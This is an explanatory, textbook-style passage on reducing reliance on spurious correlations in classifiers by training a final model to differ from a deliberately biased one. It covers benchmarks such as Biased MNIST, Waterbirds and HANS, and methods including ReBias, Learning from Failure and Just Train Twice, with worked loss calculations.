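# Training a model to differ from a deliberately biased one

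## Misleading correlations and the idea of training against a biased model

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes. It can learn the wrong thing even if every label in its training data is correct. If an incidental feature almost always accompanies the label, a model that relies on that feature looks as good as one that has learned the task, until it is given data where the feature no longer predicts the label. One family of remedies deliberately trains one model to rely on the incidental feature, then trains the model people will actually use to differ from it.

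Biased MNIST is a clear example of a misleading correlation. MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9, and Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019) made a version with coloured backgrounds in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*. They picked one colour for each digit, then gave every training image a background in its digit's colour with probability ρ and in a different colour with probability 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.999, about one training image in a thousand has a background that does not match its digit. A small image-recognition network trained on these images in the ordinary way classified 100% of new images correctly when they followed the same colouring. When the backgrounds were chosen at random, its accuracy was 10.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

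Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training set, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is. A rule that uses the background and ignores the digit is right on 999 of every 1,000 training images. A network that has learned this rule has very little loss left to remove, and a large network can remove it by memorising the one exception in each thousand. The network in this experiment was able to learn shapes. When one training image in a hundred was an exception (ρ = 0.990), Bahng and colleagues measured 89.1% accuracy on the randomly coloured images, though at ρ = 0.997 accuracy was only 33.4%.

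However, a correlation does no harm by itself. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on coloured digits, with the colour matching the digit in 99% of training images. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.34% on test images where digit and colour were unrelated, against 96.41% for a network that never saw the correlation. A network trained to name the colour instead scored 99.97%, against 100%. Colour is easier to learn than shape, and the correlation noticeably lowered the score only when colour was the misleading feature. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) call this preference for simple features shortcut bias or simplicity bias, and note that it is usually welcome because simple rules tend to carry over well to new data of the same kind.

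### Cues, groups and three accuracies

A *cue* is any feature that varies across the data, such as colour, shape or size. The *task cue* is the one people want the model to use, here the shape of the digit. A *bias cue* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task, here the colour. Which cue is the task cue and which is a bias cue depends on what people want the model to do. As Mucsányi and colleagues put it, bias is not an algorithmic concept, and a person who needed a colour detector would have to treat shape as the bias cue.

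An example is *bias-aligned* if a classifier using only the bias cue would get it right, such as a 3 in the usual colour for 3s. It is *bias-conflicting* if that classifier would get it wrong, such as a 3 in the usual colour for 7s. Nam and colleagues defined both terms this way, and researchers still use them in much the same sense. A *bias label* is an annotation giving an example's value of the bias cue, such as "red background". A *group* is all the examples that share one class label and one value of the bias cue. Ten digits and ten colours make 100 groups, ten bias-aligned and ninety bias-conflicting.

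Groups also make it easy to define the accuracies researchers use to judge these methods. A(y, b) denotes a model's accuracy on the group with label y and bias value b.

- *In-distribution accuracy* is the average of A(y, b) with each group weighted by its share of the training distribution. It is what an ordinary test set measures.
- *Unbiased accuracy* is accuracy on a test set where the bias cue and the label are unrelated. Nam and colleagues build such a set by putting equally many examples in every group, so it comes to the plain average of A(y, b).
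- *Worst-group accuracy* is the smallest A(y, b).

A rule that looks only at colour classifies every example correctly in the ten bias-aligned groups and every example incorrectly in the other ninety. With ρ = 0.999, its in-distribution accuracy is 99.9%, its unbiased accuracy is 10% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

The gap between overall and worst-group accuracy persists in newer networks. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear classifier to image features from CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text. They tested it on UrbanCars, a set of vehicle pictures with two bias cues, the background and a second object in the scene. The classifier's accuracy was 81.18% overall and 38.71% on the worst group.

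Computing worst-group accuracy requires bias labels for the test data. Researchers often use bias labels before testing as well. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) follows a common protocol in which researchers choose among trained models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, the examples held back for tuning. A method that trains without bias labels may therefore still need them to choose its settings.

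"Bias" has other meanings too. In *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 415 papers and found that two meanings were persistently confused. One is uneven performance across demographic groups, and the other is predictions that depend on some attribute, whether a protected one such as sex or a misleading one such as texture. A bias cue relates to the second meaning and need not involve people at all. In statistics, the bias of an estimator is the difference between its average value and the quantity it estimates.

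### What changes between training and test

Bahng and colleagues distinguish three situations by comparing the joint distribution of task cue, bias cue and label in training with the one at test time. Generalisation is *in-distribution* if this joint distribution stays the same. In *cross-domain* generalisation, the distribution of the bias cue changes, as when all the frogs and birds in the training photographs are in the wilderness and those in the test photographs are indoors. In *cross-bias* generalisation, the bias cue is distributed as before, but its relationship to the label changes. For example, a model trained on frogs in swamps and birds in the sky has to classify a frog against the sky. Randomly recoloured digits are another example. Training against a biased model addresses cross-bias generalisation.

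When two features fit the training labels perfectly, no training method can determine from the data alone which one was intended. For example, if every frog in the data sits in a swamp and every bird is in the sky, "frog or bird" and "swamp or sky" give exactly the same labels. Mucsányi and colleagues call such a setting *underspecified* and conclude that the missing information has to come from outside. Experiments support this. In *BiasEdit* (2026), existing methods trained on entirely bias-aligned data did very well on bias-aligned test examples but often scored below random guessing on bias-conflicting ones.

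The extra information can take several forms. Mucsányi and colleagues treat a training set with some bias-conflicting examples and bias labels as the easiest case, since one can then find those examples and give them more weight. A few labelled examples from the setting where the model will be used can also provide enough information. Training against a biased model applies to an intermediate case, where the training set contains a small number of bias-conflicting examples, perhaps under 1% of the total, but no bias labels to identify them. An assumption about what the bias cue is like then has to replace the missing labels.

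### Training against the biased model

Researchers usually assume that the bias cue is simpler than the task cue. Mucsányi and colleagues give two versions of this assumption, either that a generic model learns the bias cue first or that a model of limited capacity learns it. Each version suggests a way to get a model that relies on the bias cue without specifying the cue, for example by stopping training early or by using a network that processes only tiny patches of an image. They define an *intentionally biased model*, or *biased model* for short, as one designed to learn bias cues quickly based on such assumptions. Researchers use it only during training, not to make predictions afterwards.

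The other half of the method is what they call *"be different" supervision*, "a type of regularization that forces the final model to be different" from the biased one. Regularisation is anything added to training that steers a model towards some solutions over others. The *final model* is the one that goes into use. It still trains on the original task, so both models should answer 3 when shown a 3 in the colour associated with threes, but they should base their answers on different cues. This difference shows only on the bias-conflicting examples.

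Write f for the final model and g for the biased model. In one general form, training minimises

L(f) + λ · D(f, g)

where L(f) is the task loss of the final model, D(f, g) is some measure of how closely the two models are related, and λ sets how much that counts. In another, there is no added term, and training minimises the average over all examples of

w(x, y) · loss(f(x), y)

where the weight w of each example depends on how the biased model does on it. With every weight equal to one and λ equal to zero, both reduce to ordinary training.

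The biased model can enter this scheme in three ways:

- Weighting examples. The examples that the biased model gets wrong are probably the bias-conflicting ones, so the final model trains on them with more weight. Learning from Failure, the method of Nam and colleagues, works like this. In Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.999, a bias-conflicting image would need 999 times the weight of a bias-aligned one for the two kinds to count equally.
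- Combining predictions. During training one merges the outputs of the two models, for instance by multiplying their class probabilities and renormalising (a *product of experts*), and computes the loss on the merged prediction. Where the biased model is already confidently right, the final model has little left to learn. At test time the final model works alone.
- Enforcing independence. Here D(f, g) measures statistical dependence between the outputs of the two models, and training pushes it down. ReBias, the method of Bahng and colleagues, uses a kernel measure called the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC).

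Mucsányi and colleagues give weighting and independence as their examples of "be different" supervision. Combining predictions has the same purpose, and Bahng and colleagues treat two earlier methods of that kind as the natural comparisons for their own. Combining predictions fits the formulas above less well because it changes the input to the loss without adding a separate penalty or an explicit weight.

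One can train the biased model first, freeze it and then train the final model against it, or train both at the same time, so that the pressure on the final model shifts as the biased model changes. Learning from Failure and ReBias both train the two models at the same time.

*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) calls auxiliary models a popular strategy and describes several variants. One uses an ordinary network's mistakes on the training set to choose which examples to repeat. Another uses a committee of networks and gives an example more weight the more members misclassify it. For methods that deliberately amplify the bias, the paper holds that the final result depends heavily on how strongly the auxiliary model captures the bias in the training data. If the auxiliary model has also learned part of the task, training the main model to differ from it can make the main model lose something useful.

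### The test beds

A few datasets recur in nearly all the experiments. *Biased MNIST* has coloured backgrounds, as described above. Nam and colleagues' version of *Coloured MNIST* colours the digits themselves, with slight random variation in shade. They vary the share of bias-aligned training images from 95% to 99.5%, and at 99.5% ordinary training gets 35.34% unbiased accuracy. *Corrupted CIFAR-10* starts from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and ties each kind to one type of image corruption, such as blur or noise. It has two versions with different corruptions. On the first, ordinary training gets 17.93% unbiased accuracy when 99.5% of the training images are bias-aligned.

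Three further datasets use natural images or text. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defined the groups that later work mostly uses for them. Its own method, Group DRO, minimises the loss on the worst group and needs group labels. *Waterbirds* consists of photographed birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The label is waterbird or landbird, and the bias cue is whether the background is water or land. *CelebA* consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is blond or dark hair, and the bias cue is gender, since few of the men are blond. *MultiNLI* consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The bias cue is a negation word such as "never" or "nothing", which is disproportionately common in contradictions. All three datasets remain in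 use, for instance in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026).

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | In-distribution accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailment with negation) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

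Sagawa and colleagues report these accuracies for ordinary training. The same networks were at least 99.9% correct on the training data, even in the worst group. They had fitted the exceptions but learned nothing from them that carried over to new examples.

*HANS* is a challenge set that tests models trained on MultiNLI for a different bias cue, word overlap. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models predict "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the two nouns in the premise are swapped. In the MultiNLI training data, they counted 2,158 examples that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. They also studied two narrower rules, which apply when the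 hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit of it, and generated 10,000 test pairs for each of the three rules. Four models that did well on the ordinary MultiNLI test, including the language model BERT, mostly scored under 10% on the pairs where the rules give the wrong answer, when chance is 50%. Adding HANS-like examples to the training set reduced the problem, so the original training data was at least partly responsible. Because HANS tests word overlap while the MultiNLI groups are built on negation words, a method that does well on one may not do well on the other.

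## How to build a model that relies on the bias

A good biased model learns the bias cue and nothing else. Bahng and colleagues turn this into two conditions on the class of models the biased model comes from, such as all networks with a given architecture. Here, B stands for the bias cue, S for the task cue and X for the input.

- *Recall*: whatever the joint distribution of B and X, the class contains a model g whose output g(X) approximates p(B | X), the probability of each value of the bias cue given the input.
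- *Precision*: for every model g in the class, g(X) is independent of S given B.

The words "given B" are needed because colour and shape are correlated in the training data, so even a model that uses only colour produces outputs that correlate with shape. Precision requires the model's output to be independent of shape among images of the same colour.

If recall fails, the biased model doesn't pick up the bias cue, such as colour. It then makes errors on both bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images, so its errors don't help to find the conflicting ones, and the final model can differ from it completely while still relying on colour. If precision fails, the biased model has also learned some shape and gets some bias-conflicting images right. Those images then get less weight in the final model's training, and a penalty on similarity pushes the final model away from shape. Bahng and colleagues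 don't expect either condition to hold perfectly. They keep the task loss and encourage difference from the biased model only through a penalty, so that the final model doesn't have to ignore everything the biased model has captured.

Researchers have tried to meet the two conditions in several ways, which demand different amounts of knowledge about the bias.

| How to build the biased model | Example | What the designer must know |
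|---|---|---|
| Restrict the input | Show only one sentence of a pair | Which part of the input holds the bias cue but cannot settle the task |
| Use hand-made features | Measure how many words two sentences share | The cue itself |
| Restrict the architecture | Let the network see only tiny patches | The kind of cue, such as texture, though not its values |
| Reduce capacity or training data | Use a very small language model | That the cue is simpler than the task |
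| Stop training early | Train for a few passes over the data | That the network learns the cue first, and when to stop |
| Amplify early predictions | Change the loss function | That the network learns the cue first |

### Restricting what the model can see

The MultiNLI task is to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. A classifier given only the hypothesis cannot do this, so any accuracy above chance comes from habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses, such as their use of negation words. In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image, the equivalent is a model given only the question. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) lists both among the methods that depend on prior knowledge, along with hand-made features that record shared words or the presence of a certain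 phrase.

Such models have good precision almost by construction, but limited recall. A hypothesis-only model cannot detect word overlap between the two sentences because it receives only one of them. Bahng and colleagues suggest capturing that cue with a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words but not their order.

Restricting the architecture is less specific. On Biased MNIST, Bahng and colleagues gave both networks four convolutional layers, in which each output value depends on a small square of the layer below. The squares, or kernels, were 7×7 in the final model and 1×1 in the biased one. Each feature of the biased model therefore depended on a single pixel, and averaging over the whole image discarded the pixels' positions. The biased model could detect a red background but not the outline of a 3. It scored 100% when test images kept the training pairing of colours and digits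 and 10% when the colours were random, at every strength of correlation they tried.

The separation is much less clean in photographs. To capture texture, Bahng and colleagues used BagNet18, a variant of the standard network ResNet18 whose features each cover a patch 43 pixels wide instead of 435. On a nine-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, BagNet18 scored 67.7% on the ordinary test and 65.9% on a measure that weights rare combinations of texture and class as heavily as common ones. The second figure is rough because the researchers had to approximate texture by automatic clustering. Still, a model that used texture alone should have lost far more than two points, and small patches of a photograph probably contain real evidence about the object.

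For video, the biased model is a 2D network that processes single frames, so it can recognise a swimming pool but not a swimming stroke. It scored 50.7% on ten classes of the Kinetics action dataset and 18.4% on Mimetics, where mime artists perform the same actions without props or scenery. After ordinary training, a 3D network, which can use motion, scored 54.5% and 18.9%, so it evidently made little use of motion.

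Knowing the kind of cue is not always enough to build a model that relies on it. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, ran ReBias with its patch-based biased model on BFFHQ, a set of face photographs where the label is age and the bias cue is gender. With 1% bias-conflicting training examples, ReBias had an unbiased accuracy of 60.68%, against 60.96% for ordinary training. A patch-based model may fail to capture gender. A tiny patch is enough to see colour, but ReBias also gained almost nothing on pictures of dogs and cats with colour as the bias cue (48.70% against 48.06%). One possible reason is that a patch of fur or an ear also reveals the animal, which would be a failure of precision.

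### Small models and short training

Designers who don't know what kind of cue to expect can limit the biased model's resources instead. Jeon and colleagues used BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, as the final model and BERT-tiny, with 4 million, for the biased models. A model that small may learn that negation means contradiction, but not much of the reasoning the task requires. Mixed-capacity ensembles also pair a small model with a larger one, but train the two together. Other researchers have kept the same model and cut its training data, reasoning that a few thousand examples are enough to learn a common pattern but not its exceptions.

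One can also stop training early. Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, trains an ordinary network briefly and treats its mistakes on the training set as the bias-conflicting examples. The network has to train long enough to learn the bias cue but stop before it memorises the bias-conflicting examples. Fully trained networks fit even these examples almost perfectly in Waterbirds and CelebA, which would leave hardly any mistakes to use. *Diffusing DeBias* points out that Just Train Twice relies on validation data with bias labels to choose the stopping point, so the designer still has to know the cue.

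### Why early learning can reveal the bias

Early stopping works only if the network learns the bias cue before the task cue. The main evidence is an experiment in which Nam and colleagues swapped the target and the bias cue. Compared with training without the correlation between the two, unbiased accuracy on Coloured MNIST fell by 47.79% when the target was the digit and by 0.03% when it was colour. On the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, the drops were 71.60% when the target was the object and 1.28% when it was the corruption.

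Nam and colleagues call a bias *malignant* if training on the biased data lowers unbiased accuracy in this way, and *benign* otherwise. They interpret a malignant bias as one whose cue is easier to learn than the task cue. This is slightly circular, because the evidence that colour is easier to learn than shape is that networks end up using colour, though the learning curves provide some separate support.

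When the bias was malignant, the loss on bias-aligned examples quickly fell to nearly zero. The loss on bias-conflicting examples rose at first, and began to fall only once the model had almost fitted the aligned examples. When the bias was benign, the two losses followed nearly indistinguishable curves.

The loss on bias-conflicting images rises at first because the network learns to use colour early in training. An untrained network gives each of ten digits a probability of about 0.1, so its loss on every image is about −log 0.1, or 2.3. With 99% of images aligned, nearly all of the early updates strengthen the link between a colour and its usual digit. The network then gives a 3 in the colour of the 7s a high probability of being a 7 and a lower probability than before of being a 3, so the loss on that image rises above 2.3. Once the aligned images have almost no loss left, most of the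 gradient comes from the bias-conflicting images, and the network starts to learn their shapes or memorise them. Between these two stages, high loss is a good sign that an example is bias-conflicting.

*Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) describes the same asymmetry in a network trained on X-rays whose source was correlated with pneumonia. The network quickly picked up the source when its task was to detect pneumonia, but showed almost no sign of using the pneumonia cue when its task was to name the source.

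Just Train Twice assumes that a network learns the bias cue faster than the task cue. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) notes that this assumption still lacked a theoretical justification. It analyses a network trained on XOR, the task of deciding whether two binary inputs differ, in which neither input is informative alone. In this model the bias cue competes with the task cue and eventually suppresses it, and the paper proves that the bias cue always dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. The proof covers only this simple task, and a network may not learn a bias cue early if the cue predicts the label only weakly.

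### A loss that amplifies early predictions

Learning from Failure changes the biased model's loss to strengthen whatever the network learns early, rather than trying to stop training at the right moment. The loss is *generalised cross-entropy* (GCE), which Zhang and Sabuncu had proposed in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) to handle wrong labels. Networks tend to fit correctly labelled examples before wrongly labelled ones, so a loss that favours examples already fitted makes a network less likely to memorise wrong labels. In training a biased model, GCE discourages fitting the bias-conflicting examples in the same way.

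Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Ordinary cross-entropy is CE = −log p, and generalised cross-entropy is

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q, with 0 < q ≤ 1.

As q approaches 0, this becomes −log p. At q = 1 it is 1 − p. Differentiating both losses with respect to p gives

dCE/dp = −1/p and dGCE/dp = −p^(q−1) = p^q · (−1/p).

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the network's parameters θ is then

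∇θ GCE = p^q · ∇θ CE.

Each example's gradient is thus its cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. This factor is close to 1 when the model is confident in the correct class and close to 0 when it gives that class almost no probability.

A network computes its probabilities from raw scores, or logits, one for each class. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct class's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. Generalized cross-entropy (GCE) multiplies this gradient by p^q, so its size becomes p^q(1 − p). Nam and colleagues used q = 0.7, which they took from the original GCE paper.

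| Probability of the correct class | Gradient size, cross-entropy | Gradient size, GCE with q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.093 |
| p = 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 |

Under cross-entropy, the badly classified example has about ten times the pull of the well-classified one. Under GCE it has less than half.

The effect is larger for a whole training set. Suppose 99 aligned images have p = 0.99 and one conflicting image has p = 0.01. Under cross-entropy, the gradient sizes add up to 99 × 0.01 = 0.99 for the aligned images and 0.99 for the conflicting image, so the conflicting image has as much influence as all the aligned images together. Under GCE, the aligned images together have about 25 times as much influence as the conflicting image.

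Nothing in GCE specifies which cue is the bias cue. At the start of training, every example has roughly the same p, so the factor p^q weights them all roughly equally. It gives more weight to the aligned examples only after the network has started to use colour. If the network started with the task cue instead, GCE would amplify that. Nam and colleagues describe the knowledge their method needs as the answer to a yes-or-no question, whether the bias in the data behaves as it does in their experiments.

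To see how much GCE contributed, they replaced it with ordinary cross-entropy in the biased model and left the rest of the method unchanged. With 99% of training images aligned, the final model's unbiased accuracy on Coloured MNIST was 49.90% with cross-entropy and 74.01% with GCE, compared with 50.34% for ordinary training with no biased model. On the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, it was 25.15% with cross-entropy and 41.37% with GCE, compared with 22.72% for ordinary training. Using a biased model trained with cross-entropy was therefore little or no better than using none. The learning curves suggest why. Both kinds of biased model reached 100% on aligned examples, but the one trained with cross-entropy also got about half of the conflicting examples right, while the one trained with GCE stayed close to random guessing on them.

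Later work on pruning also suggests that a biased network still contains the task cue after ordinary training. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) removed selected neurons from ordinarily trained networks without changing the remaining weights, and the pruned networks relied less on the bias cue. The method uses bias labels and builds no biased model, but it finds usable task information in networks that seemed to have learned the bias cue instead.

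### Purer biased models

GCE reduces the influence of bias-conflicting examples without removing it. Lee and colleagues found that biased models trained with GCE did better on unbiased test data than biased models trained on bias labels. This is a flaw because a biased model is meant to rely on the bias. They then trained the biased model with plain cross-entropy on selected parts of the data, and always trained the final model on all of it with the weighting from Learning from Failure. The table gives the final model's unbiased accuracy.

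| Aligned examples kept | Conflicting examples kept | Coloured MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs and cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.48% | 62.10% | 53.10% |
| 100% | 60% | 73.87% | 73.96% | 71.00% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.58% | 79.36% | 79.22% |
| 60% | 20% | 75.75% | 75.88% | 63.86% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.21% | 69.12% | 60.78% |

Removing conflicting examples from the biased model's training data raised the final model's accuracy by 17 to 26 points, but also removing aligned examples eliminated much of that gain. The first and last rows have the same proportions of aligned and conflicting examples, yet the final model is more accurate in the last. This may be because the biased model cannot memorise conflicting examples that are missing from its training data, which would also explain why training it on a small sample can work.

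Without bias labels, one has to guess which examples to remove. Lee and colleagues' method, BiasEnsemble, trains five networks with GCE for 1,000 steps each, compared with 50,000 in the full training. It then drops every example whose label gets a probability below 0.99 from most of the five. They use five because networks with different random starting weights relied on different signs of gender, such as hair or lips. With 1% conflicting examples, the filter raised the accuracy of Learning from Failure from 76.81% to 81.17% on Coloured MNIST and from 69.24% to 75.08% on the faces. These are the best test accuracies reached during training, so they are somewhat optimistic for every method. The filter was far less thorough on photographs, leaving 24.37% of the conflicting examples in the faces and 51.42% in a set of action photographs, compared with 1.42% in Coloured MNIST.

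Jeon and colleagues found a different source of impurity, the training objective. A classifier with several classes must make its probabilities add up to one, so it can give one class a high probability just because the others look unlikely. A neutral sentence pair with no negation and little word overlap may get a high probability of "neutral" although it contains no bias cue for that class, and the method then wrongly treats it as a bias-aligned example. They replaced the single biased classifier with one yes-or-no classifier per class, such as "contradiction or not", and weighted the examples so that each classifier learned mainly its own class's bias cue. On HANS, final models trained against these classifiers reached 72.6%, compared with 67.9% against a single small classifier and 62.4% for ordinary training. Accuracy on the ordinary MultiNLI test fell from 84.5% to 82.7%. Splitting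 the classes could not help on a task that already had only two.

*Diffusing DeBias* removes all real conflicting examples by training the biased model only on synthetic images. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, is first trained on the biased training set to generate pictures of each class. Since at least 95% of the training pictures in each class share the bias cue, most generated ones have it too, and a setting called guidance strengthens whatever is typical of the class. A classifier trained on the generated pictures cannot memorise the real exceptions. On Waterbirds, replacing Learning from Failure's biased model with this classifier gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.56%. The paper lists 78.00% for the original method and 91.40% for Group DRO with bias labels.

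The comparison with the original doesn't isolate the effect of purity, because the new biased model also has a different architecture and stays frozen while the final model trains. The paper also reports that the biased model distinguished aligned from conflicting training images with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on the faces. If these figures measure accuracy over all training images, labeling every image aligned would have scored higher, at 95% and 99.5%. A more basic limit is that bird and background predict the label equally well in purely bias-aligned pictures, so a classifier can still learn the bird. Synthetic data removes the added reward for learning the task cue, but precision still depends on the background being easier to learn. The method also takes considerable computing time, with about 14 hours on one graphics processor to train the diffusion model on 19,200 face images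 reduced to 64×64 pixels.

### Networks that start out pretrained

Most of the evidence on learning order comes from small networks, many of them trained from random weights. Practitioners now usually start from a pretrained model, which already has many features before it is trained on the biased data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) compares both starting points in ResNet-18, using pictures of dogs and cats that contain a shortcut. When trained from scratch, the network favoured the shortcut both early and late in training. After pretraining on ImageNet, it favoured the animal throughout, because ImageNet contains dogs and cats and pretraining had largely taught it the task. Stopping such a network early, or amplifying its first predictions, would produce a model that relies on the animal rather than the shortcut.

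A model can also get the bias cue from pretraining, rather than learning it early in fine-tuning. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines an ImageNet-pretrained image model applied to chest X-rays. In 61.5% of the images, one of its attention heads responded to text printed in the corner. After full fine-tuning on the medical task, the rate was 62.5%, and the head still responded to the text in 121 of the 123 images originally affected.

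Neither experiment tracks which of the two cues a large pretrained model comes to rely on first. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that large language models exploit shortcuts too, but that researchers still know relatively little about how shortcuts emerge and change during training. The assumption that these models rely on the bias cue first still has to be checked case by case.

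## Weighting examples by the biased model's errors

Because the biased model errs mostly on bias-conflicting examples, its errors can stand in for the missing bias labels. The simplest rule gives an example x with label y the weight

w(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the biased model gives to the correct label. If a colour-based model gives 0.99 to the correct label of a 3 in the usual colour for 3s, that image has a weight of 0.01. If it gives 0.02 to the correct label of a 3 in the usual colour for 7s, that image has a weight of 0.98.

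Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used this rule as a baseline for their own methods, which combine the two models' predictions. They trained the biased model first and froze it, so each example's weight stayed fixed. For the word-overlap cue that HANS tests, their biased model was a linear classifier with five hand-made features, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Weighting raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.40% to 69.19% and lowered it on the ordinary MultiNLI test from 84.24% to 83.54%. None of their three ways of combining predictions did as well on HANS with BERT, though scores varied a lot from run to run. The rule made little difference on other tasks. For example, accuracy went from 39.18% to 40.06% on a visual question answering test where the common answers to each type of question differ from those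 in training.

### Relative difficulty in Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure (LfF) compares the two models instead of looking at the biased one alone. With f for the final model, g for the biased model and CE for cross-entropy, the weight is

W(x, y) = CE(g(x), y) / (CE(g(x), y) + CE(f(x), y))

which Nam and colleagues call the relative difficulty score. It is close to 1 when the biased model does much worse than the final model, and close to 0 when it does much better. Training repeats these steps:

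1. Draw a small random batch of training examples.
2. Update the biased model to reduce its generalised cross-entropy, the loss that amplifies whatever it learns early.
3. Compute W for each example in the batch.
4. Update the final model to reduce the sum of W(x, y) · CE(f(x), y) over the batch.

Suppose the biased model gives a probability of 0.99 to the correct label of an aligned image and the final model gives it 0.70. The two losses are 0.010 and 0.357, so W = 0.010 / 0.367, or about 0.03. Now suppose the biased model gives 0.02 to the correct label of a conflicting image and the final model gives it 0.30. The losses are 3.91 and 1.20, so W is about 0.76.

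The next table adds three other situations. Its last column is the size of the gradient on the correct class's logit. This equals W(1 − p), where p is the final model's probability for that class and W is held constant within the update.

| Situation | Biased model | Final model | W | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of ten digits, both models untrained | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Aligned image | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
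| Conflicting image | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Conflicting image, once the final model has learned it | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Image that both models get wrong | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

In the third row, the weights raise the conflicting image's pull from a little over twice that of the aligned image to about 65 times. If aligned images make up 99.5% of the data, there are 199 of them for every conflicting image, and together they still pull about three times as hard.

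The weighted loss is also always less than CE(g), since multiplying W by CE(f) gives CE(g) · CE(f) / (CE(g) + CE(f)). If the biased model's loss on an aligned image is 0.01, that image adds less than 0.01 to the final model's weighted loss, however badly the final model does on it. Learning from Failure thus largely stops the final model from training on images that colour alone can classify, so the model also learns little from the shapes in them.

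### How much Learning from Failure gains

Nam and colleagues varied the share of aligned training images and measured unbiased accuracy.

| Aligned share | Coloured MNIST, ordinary | Coloured MNIST, LfF | Corrupted CIFAR-10 (first version), ordinary | Corrupted CIFAR-10 (first version), LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.63% | 85.39% | 45.24% | 59.95% |
| 98% | 62.29% | 80.48% | 30.21% | 49.43% |
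| 99% | 50.34% | 74.01% | 22.72% | 41.37% |
| 99.5% | 35.34% | 63.39% | 17.93% | 31.66% |

On Coloured MNIST, the gain grows from 8 points to 28 as conflicting images become rarer. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the gain is largest in the middle of the range, and at 99.5% the final model still misclassifies two images in three.

But the final model is less accurate than the ordinary one on aligned images. One image in ten in these unbiased test sets is aligned, so accuracy on aligned images can be calculated from the overall score and the score for conflicting images. When 99.5% of training images are aligned, it comes to about 100% for ordinary training and 62% for Learning from Failure on Coloured MNIST, and to about 85% and 59% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The ordinary model would therefore do much better on new data that resembled the training data.

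The results on photographs are more mixed. On CelebA, with gender as the bias cue, unbiased accuracy rose from 70.25% to 84.24% for predicting hair colour, but only from 62.00% to 66.20% for predicting heavy make-up.

Nam and colleagues also built a set called Biased Action Recognition (BAR), which covers six actions. The training photographs show each action in a typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall, diving under water or vaulting against the sky, and the test photographs show the same actions elsewhere. Average accuracy over the six actions was 51.85% with ordinary training, 59.74% with ReBias and 62.98% with Learning from Failure. The last two scores had standard deviations of 1.49 and 2.76 points over three runs, so it is uncertain which of the two methods is better. ReBias scored higher than Learning from Failure on diving (51.57% against 34.59%) and lower on fishing (54.76%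 against 75.39%).

It is not obvious why weighting helps on BAR, because a training set of typical pairs should contain few or no bias-conflicting photographs. Nam and colleagues suggest that the weights make the final model concentrate on relatively hard training images. That may be right, but hard images are not necessarily bias-conflicting, and the experiment does not separate the two.

### Just Train Twice

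Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replaced the continuous weights with a yes-or-no decision made once. Their method, JTT, has two stages:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for T passes over the data, few enough that it has not memorised the exceptions. Collect every training example that it misclassifies. This is the *error set*.
2. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once. Train the final model on it in the ordinary way.

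With λ = 1, this is ordinary training. The choice of T considerably affects the results. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes and lower when it trained for fewer or more.

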